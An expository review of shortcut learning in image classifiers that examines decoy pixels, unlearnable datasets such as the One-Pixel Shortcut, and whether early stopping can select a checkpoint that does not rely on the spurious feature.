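# Decoy pixels and early stopping: when a network relies on a spurious feature present in every training sample

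## The set-up: a pixel that gives away the label, and the validation set that decides when to stop

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a trained model bases its predictions on a property of the data that accompanied the right answer during training but has nothing to do with the task. Such a model does well on data like its training data and badly on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

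A decoy pixel is about the simplest kind of spurious feature. An experimenter adds a single pixel or tiny patch to every training image, and its position or colour encodes the label. A network trained on these images can score almost perfectly on them and fail once the pixel or patch is removed. Whether stopping training early would prevent this failure depends on what the network learns at each stage of training, and researchers disagree about that.

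### Decoy MNIST

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) modified MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, by putting a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit and 255 is white, so it ranges from white for a 0 to nearly black (30) for a 9. In the test images, the shade is random and carries no information about the digit.

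Their small network had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. It reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST, but 99.6% and 55% on Decoy MNIST. In one of their examples, the network misclassifies a 7 as a 3 because of the square in the corner.

Guessing would give about 10%, so 55% is far from total failure. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the two rules being closer in difficulty than one might think, because the decoy rule is not simple and the digits are not complex. To use the square, a network has to find it in one of four corners and then tell ten greys apart. The 55% also comes from a single network and one version of the dataset. *Correcting Classification* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2021) reports 72.5% for a Bayesian convolutional network on its own version of decoy MNIST, and results under that name are not directly comparable.

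### Spurious features, core features, shortcuts and coverage

The grey square is a spurious feature, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The digit's shape is a core feature, meaning it is relevant to the label. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut only when the trained network uses it in place of core features. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise treats correlations as properties of the dataset and shortcuts as properties of the model.

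*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more formal definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and sets two conditions. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks; in deployment, it carries none. This definition fits the decoy pixel badly. Where a digit's shape already determines its label, the square adds no information, so the training condition fails even for a network that uses only the square. The survey's definition avoids this problem because it counts any correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task as spurious, and explicitly allows a correlation coefficient of one.

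Coverage is the share of training samples that carry the spurious feature. It is full in Decoy MNIST, where every training image has a square whose shade matches its label. A sample in which the feature is absent, or points to the wrong label, is a counterexample. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, use coverage just short of full. They blend a small MNIST digit into the upper-left corner of photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and match the digit to the class in 127 of every 128 images, or in 15 of every 16. In their clean version, each photograph carries a random digit. "Clean" can thus mean that an image has no spurious feature either because the mark is missing or because it is present but uninformative.

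### Why the data cannot choose

The possible images can be arranged in a table with one row for each of the ten digits and one column for each of the ten shades of the square. With full coverage, every training image falls on the diagonal, where a 3 has the shade for 3 and a 7 has the shade for 7, and the other ninety cells are empty. A rule that reads only the digit and a rule that reads only the square give the same answer on the diagonal. If both solve the training set, both have zero training error, as does any mixture of them. The two rules disagree only in the ninety cells that contain no training images.

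Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) each solve the task, so nothing in the training data identifies shape as the intended rule. The network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once they controlled for it.

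The architecture and the training process, rather than the data, must then determine which feature the network relies on. Ross and colleagues demonstrate this with a set of 5-by-5 colour images. In one class, the four corner pixels are the same colour and the three top-middle pixels are all different colours. The other class has neither property, so either rule is enough to tell the classes apart. Their network learned the corner rule on every random restart. When they penalised it for sensitivity to the corners, the same network learned the other rule, which shows that it could represent both. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one simple two-layer network that the spurious feature ends up dominating when its correlation with the label is as strong as it can be.

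The two rules are tied in principle, but seldom exactly on real images, because some handwriting is hard to read but the grey squares are always clear. This is presumably why the training accuracy of Ross and colleagues' network rose from 98% to 99.6% when the squares were added. Training also reduces a loss, a graded measure of error that keeps falling after every image is classified correctly, and two equally accurate rules can lower it at very different speeds.

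### Unlearnable datasets

Accidental spurious features rarely appear in every training image. If most cows in a dataset are photographed on grass, for example, there are usually still some on beaches. Most experiments in which every image carries a mark come from separate research on data protection, which began with the worry that companies collect personal photographs from the internet and train on them without consent. In this research, an unlearnable dataset is a training set whose owner has altered every image so that networks trained on it fail on clean images.

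Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed a way to do this by changing each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, which is too little for people to notice. They compute noise that makes the training error as low as possible, so that little remains for the network to learn from the picture itself. The noise can be the same for all images of a class (class-wise) or different for each image (sample-wise). A ResNet-18, a common image network, reaches about 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after ordinary training, but it reached only 19.9% after training with sample-wise noise and 16.4% with class-wise noise.

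The owner has good reason to alter every image, since each untouched one is a counterexample from which a network can learn the actual content. Early stopping is also a concern. If a network becomes useful before it comes to rely on the shortcut, a third party can stop training at that point and the protection is worthless. These papers therefore often track clean accuracy throughout training, which makes them a good source on decoy pixels even though they were written for other purposes.

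Class-wise noise is clearly a spurious feature, though it is spread over the whole picture. This is less obvious for sample-wise noise, because no two images share a pattern. But Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, compared the sample-wise patterns that minimise error and found them more alike within a class than between classes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.123 against 0.002. The alteration most similar to the decoy pixel is the One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes one pixel per class. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, measured the size of the various alterations. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the biggest change to any value averages 0.68 for the One-Pixel Shortcut and 0.03 for Huang and colleagues' noise. The overall size of the change is similar (1.07 against 1.49 in Euclidean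 norm), but the One-Pixel Shortcut concentrates it in a single pixel, while the noise spreads it over the whole picture.

### Training and the early-stopping rule

A network starts with random weights. Each training step computes the loss on a small batch of images and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, which takes about 235 steps for MNIST's 60,000 training images in batches of 256. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, usually at the end of an epoch. A run of 100 epochs thus leaves up to 100 networks, the last of which has the lowest training loss, or close to it.

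The network at the end of training is often not the best one, so early stopping keeps the checkpoint that scores best on validation data, images held out from training. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, describe the usual procedure. After each epoch, it measures accuracy on the validation set. If the accuracy is the highest so far, it saves the network and sets a counter to zero; otherwise it adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches a fixed limit, called the patience, it stops training and reloads the saved network. A short patience may end the run before a later, higher peak in validation accuracy, while a very long one amounts to picking the best network from the whole run.

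Early stopping can only select a checkpoint from the training run. If every checkpoint relies on the decoy, the selected one will too, however good the validation set is.

### Clean and contaminated validation data

A validation set is usually split off at random from the training data. When every training image carries the decoy, every image in the split carries it too. Zhu and colleagues define an unlearnable dataset as one where training gives low accuracy on clean test images and high accuracy on altered validation images. Someone who splits such a dataset and sees a good validation score will conclude that training has worked. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained on random class-wise noise scored 100.0% on contaminated validation images and 10.46% on clean ones, which is about chance.

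A simple model shows why accuracy on contaminated data and accuracy on data with random marks move apart during training. Suppose a network's output follows the mark on a share *r* of the images and follows the digit on the rest, where it is right with probability *a*. On contaminated data its accuracy is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*, since the mark always gives the correct label. On data with random marks it is *r*/*K* + (1 − *r*)*a*, where *K* is the number of classes, since the mark matches the label by chance one time in *K*. Take *K* = 10 and *a* = 0.96, the test accuracy on plain MNIST. With *r* at zero, both scores are 96%. With *r* at one half, the contaminated score is 98% and the random-mark score is 53%, close to what Ross and colleagues measured. With *r* at one, they are 100% and 10%. Real networks blend evidence instead of switching between two rules, but greater reliance on the mark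 still raises the contaminated score and lowers the random-mark score. Early stopping on contaminated data therefore picks the checkpoint that relies most on the mark.

Zhu and colleagues' learning curves fit this. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, training accuracy on altered data quickly rose to 100%, while accuracy on clean test images either did not rise or rose slightly and soon fell back.

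A flawed validation set can still work for early stopping if its errors are random. Toner and Storkey study training labels that are wrong at random, with a validation set that has the same kind of errors. If a fraction η of labels is wrong, spread evenly over *c* classes, a network with true error *R* has an error of *R*(1 − *c*η/(*c* − 1)) + η on the noisy set. For ten classes and 36% wrong labels, that is 0.36 + 0.6*R*, so the network with the lowest true error also has the lowest error on the noisy set. They contrast this with systematic noise shared by training and validation data, which early stopping is unlikely to correct. Their example is a regression problem in which someone adds a small positive amount to every target in both sets. A decoy pixel is systematic in the same way, though it is in the images rather than the labels.

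Ross and colleagues faced the same problem when choosing the strength of their penalty. They warn that validation accuracy may be a poor guide to test accuracy when the training and validation sets share a confound, and they recommend balancing the terms of the loss instead. So early stopping can help against a decoy only if someone has or can make clean images and uses them to decide when to stop.

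### Tests of reliance

Reliance is how much a network's predictions change when someone removes the spurious feature, swaps it for that of another class, or randomises it. Removal is the obvious test, and Tsoy and Konstantinov use a version of it. They measure shortcut learning as the increase in error on clean test images when a network trains on marked images instead of clean ones. A large increase is a little ambiguous, because the network may be relying on the mark or may just do badly on images unlike those it trained on.

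Swapping the mark is a sharper test, because the mark and the image are both present and point to different labels. Kim and Sandoval-Segura expect that with a pure shortcut, where the mark alone determines the output, accuracy will be 100% when each test image has the matching mark, 0% with a mismatched mark, and 1/*K* with a random mark. They then ran these three tests on networks trained on four unlearnable datasets.

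| Mark in the training images | Matching mark (%) | Next class's mark (%) | Random mark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure shortcut, ten classes (expected) | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| One pixel per class | 86.33 | 0.86 | 12.41 |
| Autoregressive noise | 100 | 0 | 10.40 |
| Noise in four regions | 99.99 | 0.25 | 10.42 |
| A different blur per class | 93.17 | 6.38 | 14.88 |

The two kinds of noise are, in practice, pure shortcuts. The blur is nearly one, but the network still classified about 6% of the images correctly despite the wrong blur. A random pixel matches the class one time in ten, which accounts for 8.6 of the 12.4 points of accuracy in the single-pixel test. The nine wrong pixels must therefore average about 4% accuracy, well above the 0.86% for the next class's pixel. Some pixels evidently override the image less thoroughly than others, so a swap test with only one wrong class can overstate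 reliance.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, adding the class-wise noise of Huang and colleagues to images of other classes. The network predicted the label of the noise every time, and it was equally accurate on the noise alone. However, all of these tests measure only the output, and a network whose output always follows the mark may still compute the shape of the digit internally.

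## The view that the decoy is learned first, so no checkpoint is free of it

Using a decoy pixel is much simpler than recognising an aeroplane, because the network only has to respond to one colour in one place, and the same response is right for every image of the class. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple patterns before complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. On this view, a network picks up the pixel within the first few epochs, before it has learned much about the images. The training loss then falls so far that little remains to drive further learning. Any checkpoint that scores well enough to be worth keeping already relies on the decoy, so early stopping cannot select one that is free of it.

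### The first single-pixel experiments

Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, asked whether image networks favour an object's shape, as people do. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels. For each class they picked a random position and colour, then set the single pixel at that position to that colour in every training image of the class. Their two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which should have given them a good start on shapes. Both classified test images almost perfectly when the images contained the pixel for their class. Accuracy fell to zero when the pixel belonged to another class, and to chance when there was no added pixel.

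A pixel that never varies is an unusually reliable signal, so Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, varied its position and colour from image to image around an average for each class. This made little difference to VGG-16, but ResNet-101 did somewhat better than before on images without the pixel. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not help. A VGG-16 trained from scratch on the original small images behaved similarly, so the result does not depend on enlarging the images or on pretraining.

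They also tested whether learning to classify some images by their content stops a network from relying on the pixel for others. In one experiment, three of the ten classes carried a pixel and the other seven were unaltered. VGG-16 reached nearly 90% accuracy on the seven unaltered classes. On the three marked classes it scored nearly 100% with the pixel and below chance without it. The network thus learned to use image content for the unaltered classes, but not for the classes where a pixel was enough. The below-chance score is not very surprising, because in this set-up a missing pixel is itself evidence that the image belongs to one of the seven unaltered classes.

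In the other experiment, VGG-16 trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 until it reached nearly 90% accuracy, and then trained on marked images. Its accuracy fell to 0% on images with the wrong pixel and close to chance on images without a pixel. This is strong evidence that a network readily learns to rely on a decoy, but it counts against the claim about checkpoints, because the network was accurate and did not rely on the pixel when the second phase began. A decoy can evidently displace what a network has already learned, so reliance on the decoy at the end of training does not show that the network learned it first.

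In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) asked whether someone could plant a weakness in a network by altering a public dataset. They marked only one class, setting the blue value to zero at the same randomly chosen position in all of its training and validation images. This changes about 0.03% of the numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image. In the test images, they applied the same change to a different class instead. They trained six networks for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number digits from Google Street View.

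On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 misclassified 90.1% of the marked test images, compared with 5.3% after ordinary training. For DenseNet-121, the most accurate of the six networks after ordinary training, the rates were 60.7% and 2.6%. ResNet-18 was the least affected, misclassifying 42.4%, compared with 23.8% after ordinary training. Alberti and colleagues attribute this to its design for much larger images, which also made it unusually inaccurate after ordinary training. On SVHN, the rates ranged from 40.9% to 98.9%.

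*A single pixel to fool an algorithm*, a report on this work in the magazine Horizons, adds that five of the networks recognised under 1% of unaltered images from the class that had carried the pixel in training. This figure needs some caution because the report also gives five as the number of networks that misclassified more than 70% of the marked images, whereas the paper gives four.

These networks relied on the pixel by epoch 20 at the latest. One network's training and validation accuracy curves looked the same as in an ordinary run, because the validation images also contained the pixel.

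### How the One-Pixel Shortcut works

The best-known decoy pixel comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*. To make a dataset unlearnable, they searched for the most conspicuous pixel in each class rather than picking pixels at random. They tried every position in a 32-by-32 image with each of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 1, which gives 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 candidates per class.

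For each candidate, the search measures how much the change would alter each image of the class. This is the difference between the old and the new value, added up over the three colour channels. The candidate's score is

score = (mean change over the class) / (variance of the change over the class).

A high score means that the new colour is far from what these images normally have at that position, and by a similar amount in each image. If one candidate changes the images by 2.4 on average with a variance of 0.3, and another by 1.8 with a variance of 0.1, their scores are 8 and 18. The search therefore picks the second candidate, whose change is smaller but steadier, and paints that pixel into every image of the class.

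The search uses no network and takes about 30 seconds for CIFAR-10, while generating Huang and colleagues' noise takes about half an hour. The search also needs few images. When Wu and colleagues searched only 1% of the data and applied the result to all of it, clean accuracy still fell to 32.87%.

With the full search, a ResNet-18 trained on the marked images scored 15.56% on clean test images, compared with 94.01% after training on clean images. Wu and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs, reaching nearly 100% training accuracy, and found similar drops in very different designs. In the table, CVT-7-4 and CCT-7-3×1 are compact vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and the others are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

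| Network | Clean accuracy after clean training (%) | Clean accuracy after One-Pixel Shortcut training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.27 | 22.19 |
| CVT-7-4 | 87.46 | 18.21 |
| CCT-7-3×1 | 88.98 | 17.95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10 | 11.45 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01 | 15.56 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08 | 12.76 |

Clean accuracy showed no trend with network size, even though a larger network might have the capacity to learn both the pixel and the picture. Wu and colleagues trained six WideResNets, from 0.37 million to 145.84 million parameters, and their clean accuracy stayed between 14.74% and 21.75%. The smallest scored 21.20% and the largest 18.04%.

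The method also worked on larger photographs. On 100 classes of ImageNet, three networks scored between 9.68% and 11.48% on clean images, compared with 64% to 76% after clean training. Guessing among 100 classes gives 1%, so these networks did about ten times better than chance. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks also scored clearly above their chance level of 10%. The networks therefore learned some of the images' content, and Wu and colleagues' conclusion that they capture only the altered pixels and nothing of the images' meaning is slightly too strong.

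Clean accuracy is much higher when the pixel is chosen arbitrarily rather than by search. As a baseline, Wu and colleagues gave each class a random position and a random colour. Every training image still had a pixel, but clean accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. In another variant they kept the searched position but drew the colour at random for each image, and accuracy was 46.22%. When they fixed the colour for each class and let the position vary, it was 85.34%. A fixed position is evidently easier for a network to use than a fixed colour.

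The random-pixel baseline is hard to reconcile with the results of Malhotra and Bowers, whose random pixels reduced accuracy to chance. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the training images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, which moves the pixel. Their shortcut is sensitive to this kind of augmentation, and stronger versions of it restore much of the accuracy. Whatever the reason, a network can still learn from the rest of the image when every training sample contains a one-pixel decoy. The strongest evidence for the view comes from pixels chosen to be as conspicuous as possible.

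### Evidence that the pixel comes first

To check that the low clean accuracy comes from the pixel, Wu and colleagues moved the change made to each training image, along with that image's label, to a different, randomly chosen image. A network that ignores the change should give the transferred label about one time in ten. The network trained on the One-Pixel Shortcut gave it for 72.43% of these shuffled images, compared with 9.82% for a network trained on clean images. When the same test was run with the noise of Huang and colleagues, a network trained on that noise gave the transferred label for 48.97%.

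The 72.43% may well understate the network's reliance on the decoy. Wu and colleagues subtract the pixel's original value in one image from the target colour, then add the difference to a new image. The result matches the target colour only if both images had the same colour at that position, so the network often saw a pixel somewhat different from the one in training.

Every network reached very high training accuracy within several epochs, much sooner than on clean images. Since the images were otherwise identical, the decoy pixel must account for the faster learning, so the networks were already using it by then.

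Wu and colleagues also recorded how far the weights had moved from their random starting values θ₀, measured as ‖θ − θ₀‖, the square root of the summed squared changes. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the network trained on marked images had moved much less than the one trained on clean images. They connect this with a common finding that gradient descent in large networks tends to end at a solution close to where it started. A solution that uses the image content also exists, since the network trained on clean data classifies 99.52% of the marked training images correctly, but it is further from θ₀, and training on marked images settles on the nearer solution.

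Their own fine-tuning result counts against this explanation. When they took a ResNet-18 already trained on clean CIFAR-10 and continued training it on the marked images, it too ended up with a solution that generalises badly. Such a network starts almost exactly at a solution that classifies by image content. If networks settled on the solution closest to their starting point, this one should have kept that solution. Instead it came to rely on the pixel, as VGG-16 did in the two-phase experiment of Malhotra and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also found that the loss surface is flatter around the pixel solution, which they take to make that solution harder to leave. This might explain why networks continue to rely on the pixel, but not why a network that can already classify by image content would start to do so.

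### Theorems on which feature grows first

Three theoretical papers give conditions under which a spurious feature is learned faster than a core feature. They use much simpler networks and data than the experiments, and they define a "simple" feature differently.

The most transparent argument is by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Each image has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and a mark *a*, also +1 or −1, which equals the label in a share α of the training images. The sign of the network's output is its prediction. They make several strong assumptions:

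- The network is infinitely wide, so that the effect of training on one image on the output for another stays constant throughout training.
- Its output is the sum of a core part and a spurious part, which share no weights.
- Its average output at the start is zero.
- Training on image *i* moves the core part of the output for image *j* in proportion to β_c *y_i* *y_j*, and the spurious part in proportion to β_s *a_i* *a_j*. The numbers β_c and β_s are the strengths of the two features.

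The average output is zero at the start, so every training image initially pushes the output towards its own label with the same force, one half. Averaged over the training set, the core part moves towards the true label at β_c/2. The spurious part moves towards the mark's label at β_s(2α − 1)/2, because the images with a wrong mark cancel part of the effect of those with a right one. The spurious part therefore grows faster exactly when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. When this holds, images with a wrong mark have a higher loss than guessing would give for a period after the start.

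The theorem includes full coverage (α = 1), where the condition is β_s > β_c. But Fazla and Hashemi leave the two strengths unspecified, so the theorem does not determine whether one pixel is stronger in this sense than a whole picture. Their illustration uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs on land or water backgrounds. A ResNet-50's output for the background alone settled much sooner than its output for the bird alone.

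Under their assumptions, at full coverage, the mark and the label agree on every training image, so training always pushes both parts by the same factor and their ratio stays at β_s to β_c throughout. If β_s is larger, the network misclassifies an image with a wrong mark at every checkpoint. If the mark is missing, only the core part contributes, and on average it points to the right label at every checkpoint. Early stopping would make no difference in either case. Many real networks, however, fall to nearly chance accuracy once the pixel is gone. The assumption of separate weights may explain this difference, because both features pass through the same layers in a real network.

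Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, derive the strengths from the data. In their model, each input is the sum of a core feature *v_c*, a spurious feature *v_s* and random noise, with all features at right angles to one another. The network has two layers, is wide compared with the number of input dimensions, and trains by gradient descent on squared error. Early in training such a network behaves almost like a linear model. The core feature's contribution to the output then grows in proportion to

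‖*v_c*‖² × (images in the class),

and the spurious feature's contribution in proportion to

‖*v_s*‖² × (images in the class with the feature − images in the other class with it).

From this they prove that the network's output soon separates the images with the usual spurious feature from the exceptions. In an experiment on coloured digits, where most digits of a class share a colour, a small network's output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch.

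The separation result is vacuous at full coverage, because the training set has no exceptions to separate. The growth formulas still apply. If every image in a class carries that class's mark and no image in the other class does, the two counts are equal, and the larger feature grows faster.

A second theorem covers a somewhat later stage of training and depends on noise instead of size. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as its variation divided by its size. If this ratio is much lower for the spurious feature than for the core feature, the network's output for typical images comes to depend almost entirely on the spurious feature. The theorem requires that exceptions be few, and a dataset with none meets this requirement.

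The two theorems may have conflicting implications for a decoy pixel. A pixel of fixed colour has almost no noise, which gives it a strong advantage under the second theorem. But it is one pixel among 1,024, and its size may well be smaller than that of the features that make up the picture. In that case the content would grow faster at first and the pixel would dominate later, contrary to the view that the decoy is learned first.

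*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* has the result most directly relevant to checkpoints. It studies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the XOR ("exclusive or") function. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share λ of the samples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers, both trained on a standard classification loss with fresh samples at every step.

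The proof follows the weights through two phases:

1. In the first phase, which is short, the network is still close to its random start. The weights on the spurious number and on the XOR pattern both grow geometrically. However, the spurious weights receive a direct push from the data at every step, and the corresponding push for the XOR pattern is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. By the end of the phase, the network's prediction follows the third number on almost every input.
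2. In the second phase, the network classifies most samples correctly and with growing confidence. The loss on those samples shrinks, and with it the force that could teach the network the XOR pattern. The spurious weights keep growing, ever more slowly, and the XOR weights stay close to their starting size.

The theorem describes the network after about log(*d*)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. By then, the same network would have learned XOR if the spurious number were absent. When it is present, accuracy tends to 100% on samples where that number is right and to 0% where it is wrong, as *d* grows. The XOR weights hardly grow at any point, so no checkpoint up to then has learned XOR. This proves the view's full claim for one model.

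The theorem does not quite cover a spurious feature present in every sample, because it assumes that λ is positive. It also assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, so that counterexamples become vanishingly rare. Otherwise, they could eventually reverse the growth of the spurious feature. Without any counterexamples, nothing would reverse that growth, so the result presumably still holds, but the paper does not state this case.

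A larger difference between XOR and photographs is that photographs contain easy hints, such as overall colour, that a network can begin to learn at once. XOR has none. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of pixel values, fits 46.53% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. The decoys are even easier to learn. With random class-wise noise of 8/255 per value, a linear classifier built directly from the noise patterns got 49,963 of 50,000 altered images right. This supports the idea that decoys are simpler than images, but both contain simple features, and the theorem does not cover which of two simple features a network learns first.

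### Clean accuracy before the end of training

For the One-Pixel Shortcut, Wu and colleagues report final accuracy, the clean accuracy at the end of training. Whether early stopping could help depends on peak accuracy, the best clean accuracy at any epoch. A network with a final accuracy of 15.56% could have peaked at 16% in the first epoch or at 60% in the third. No epoch-by-epoch clean accuracy appears to be published, although measuring it would take only one ordinary training run with a clean test after every epoch.

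The fast rise in training accuracy does not show how heavily a network relies on the decoy pixel. In a simple model, a network follows the pixel on a share *r* of images and classifies the rest by their content with accuracy *a*. A training accuracy of 95% fits both *r* = 0.83 with *a* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5 with *a* = 0.9. On images with random decoy pixels, the first network would score about 20% and the second 50%. Both already rely on the pixel, but the second would be well worth saving.

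## The view that image content is learned first and the decoy takes over later

On a second view, a network trained on marked images first learns something about the images themselves, so its accuracy on clean images rises for a few epochs. It then comes to rely on the mark, and this accuracy falls. If this is right, early stopping can help, because some early checkpoint classifies clean images better than the final network does.

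In the two-phase experiments by Malhotra and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, a network first learned from clean images, and a decoy pixel later displaced what it had learned. The second view requires the same displacement to happen within a single run in which every training image contains the decoy.

### The three-epoch window

The main evidence comes from Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*. They trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 with every image altered, and tracked its accuracy on the training images and on clean test images. Both rose for about three epochs. Training accuracy then jumped, while clean test accuracy dropped sharply. By the end of ordinary training, clean test accuracy was 21.86%, compared with 92.41% for a network trained on clean images.

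This experiment alters the images with robust error-minimising noise, a later variant of Huang and colleagues' noise. The original noise fails against adversarial training, which shifts each training image slightly in the direction that most increases the error. The robust variant keeps the error low even after such a shift. Unlike a decoy pixel, both kinds of noise are faint and spread over the whole image.

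Dang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in two larger networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-34-10, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The ResNet-50 runs used the robust noise again, but they describe the WideResNet-34-10 images only as "perturbed". For the One-Pixel Shortcut, they give final accuracies but no learning curves. Six networks ended with accuracies between 17.25% and 31.67% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Slowing the early layers during training raised these accuracies considerably, so a network can learn content from images that all carry the pixel. It is still unknown whether it does so for a few epochs of ordinary training.

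The rise in clean accuracy shows that the network is learning content, because the clean test images contain no noise. But it may be learning the noise at the same time, and Dang and colleagues describe the early epochs as a period when it learns both. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied the complexity of a spurious feature and likewise found that the learning phases of spurious and core features are not always separable. The gap between accuracy on marked images and accuracy on clean ones is a rough guide to how much the mark contributes. The mark can't be contributing much if a network scores 50% on marked images and 48% on clean ones, but it is probably contributing a lot if the scores are 90% and 48%.

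The window is slight or missing in the learning curves of Zhu, Yu and Gao, whose learning rates were at least ten times lower than Dang and colleagues' starting rate of 0.1. The noise also differed, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

There is some reason to expect a network to learn image content before the decoy takes over, at least when the decoy is faint noise. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained models ranging from a linear classifier to a ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 images. The linear classifiers still reached over 30% accuracy on clean images, while deep networks fell to as low as 10%. They attribute this to the limit on the size of the noise, which barely changes the pixel values that a linear classifier works on directly, whereas a deep network can amplify small changes from layer to layer. If deep networks start out almost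 like linear models, as Yang and colleagues' two-layer networks do, they would learn some simple content, such as typical colours, in the first epochs, before their layers have learned to amplify the noise.

The same work also weakens the argument that decoys are always simpler than images. A linear classifier separates the classes less well on images with autoregressive noise, where each pixel's noise depends on its neighbours' noise, than on clean images. A network may well learn content before it learns noise of this kind, but it is harder to see why it would learn content before a single conspicuous pixel.

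Once the window has closed, further ordinary training seems unlikely to reopen it. Dang and colleagues found that the average gradient in an early layer quickly became small on altered images, leaving little to drive further learning of content. They also tested whether learning content for longer gives lasting protection. Their modified training method had kept some networks from collapsing, but when they returned these networks to ordinary training on the same images, clean accuracy collapsed.

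### The frozen-layer experiment

Dang and colleagues then asked which part of the network is responsible for the collapse. A ResNet-18 consists mainly of eight residual blocks, which are short groups of layers. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10, reaching 92.41% test accuracy.
2. They created a second ResNet-18 with random weights, replaced its first two blocks with those of the clean network, and froze them so that training could not change them.
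3. They created a third ResNet-18 in the same way, but replaced and froze the last two blocks.
4. They trained the second and third networks on the altered images and tested both on clean ones.

The network with clean early blocks was more accurate. Dang and colleagues conclude that the early layers make the network rely on the noise, because once they respond to it, they pass misleading signals even to sound later layers. Most of a ResNet-18's weights are in its last blocks, so the difference in accuracy does not come from leaving fewer weights to train. Other networks gave the same ordering on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although the paper's caption and text differ on which networks these were.

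A simpler explanation of the result may be that frozen early layers tuned to clean pictures weaken faint noise before it reaches any trainable layer. If only the late layers are frozen, the trainable early layers receive the noise directly and can learn to turn it into the signals the late layers use to recognize each class. The experiment shows where noise can be blocked, but not when the early layers start responding to it. A decoy pixel changes one spot much more strongly than the noise does, so early layers tuned to clean pictures would presumably let more of it through.

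A similar experiment by Tsoy and Konstantinov gave the opposite ordering. They trained one network on clean images and another on images with the corner digit, keeping one part of the second network identical to the same part of the first throughout training. For a ResNet-18, a strongly visible digit with nearly full coverage increased the error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%. Matching only the first two residual blocks to the clean network removed 9.8% of this increase, while matching only the last two removed 66.0%.

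Their networks had already trained on ImageNet, so the early layers started with useful general filters and may have needed less protection. The mark was also visible, and there were a few counterexamples. Across several datasets and architectures, they found that no single part of a network accounts for shortcut learning. The early layers may therefore be important only when the noise is faint or the network is trained from scratch.

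### The analogy with wrong labels

Much of the appeal of early stopping comes from research on training sets with some wrong labels. Correct labels follow a shared rule, so learning from one correctly labelled cat helps a network recognise others. Random wrong labels push the weights in scattered directions that largely cancel out. Networks therefore tend to learn the rule first and memorise the exceptions later, and this memorisation can make them less accurate on new images. Stopping after the network has learned the rule but before it memorises the exceptions avoids most of that damage. Dang and colleagues' curves have the same shape, which suggests treating the decoy as another nuisance that a network learns late.

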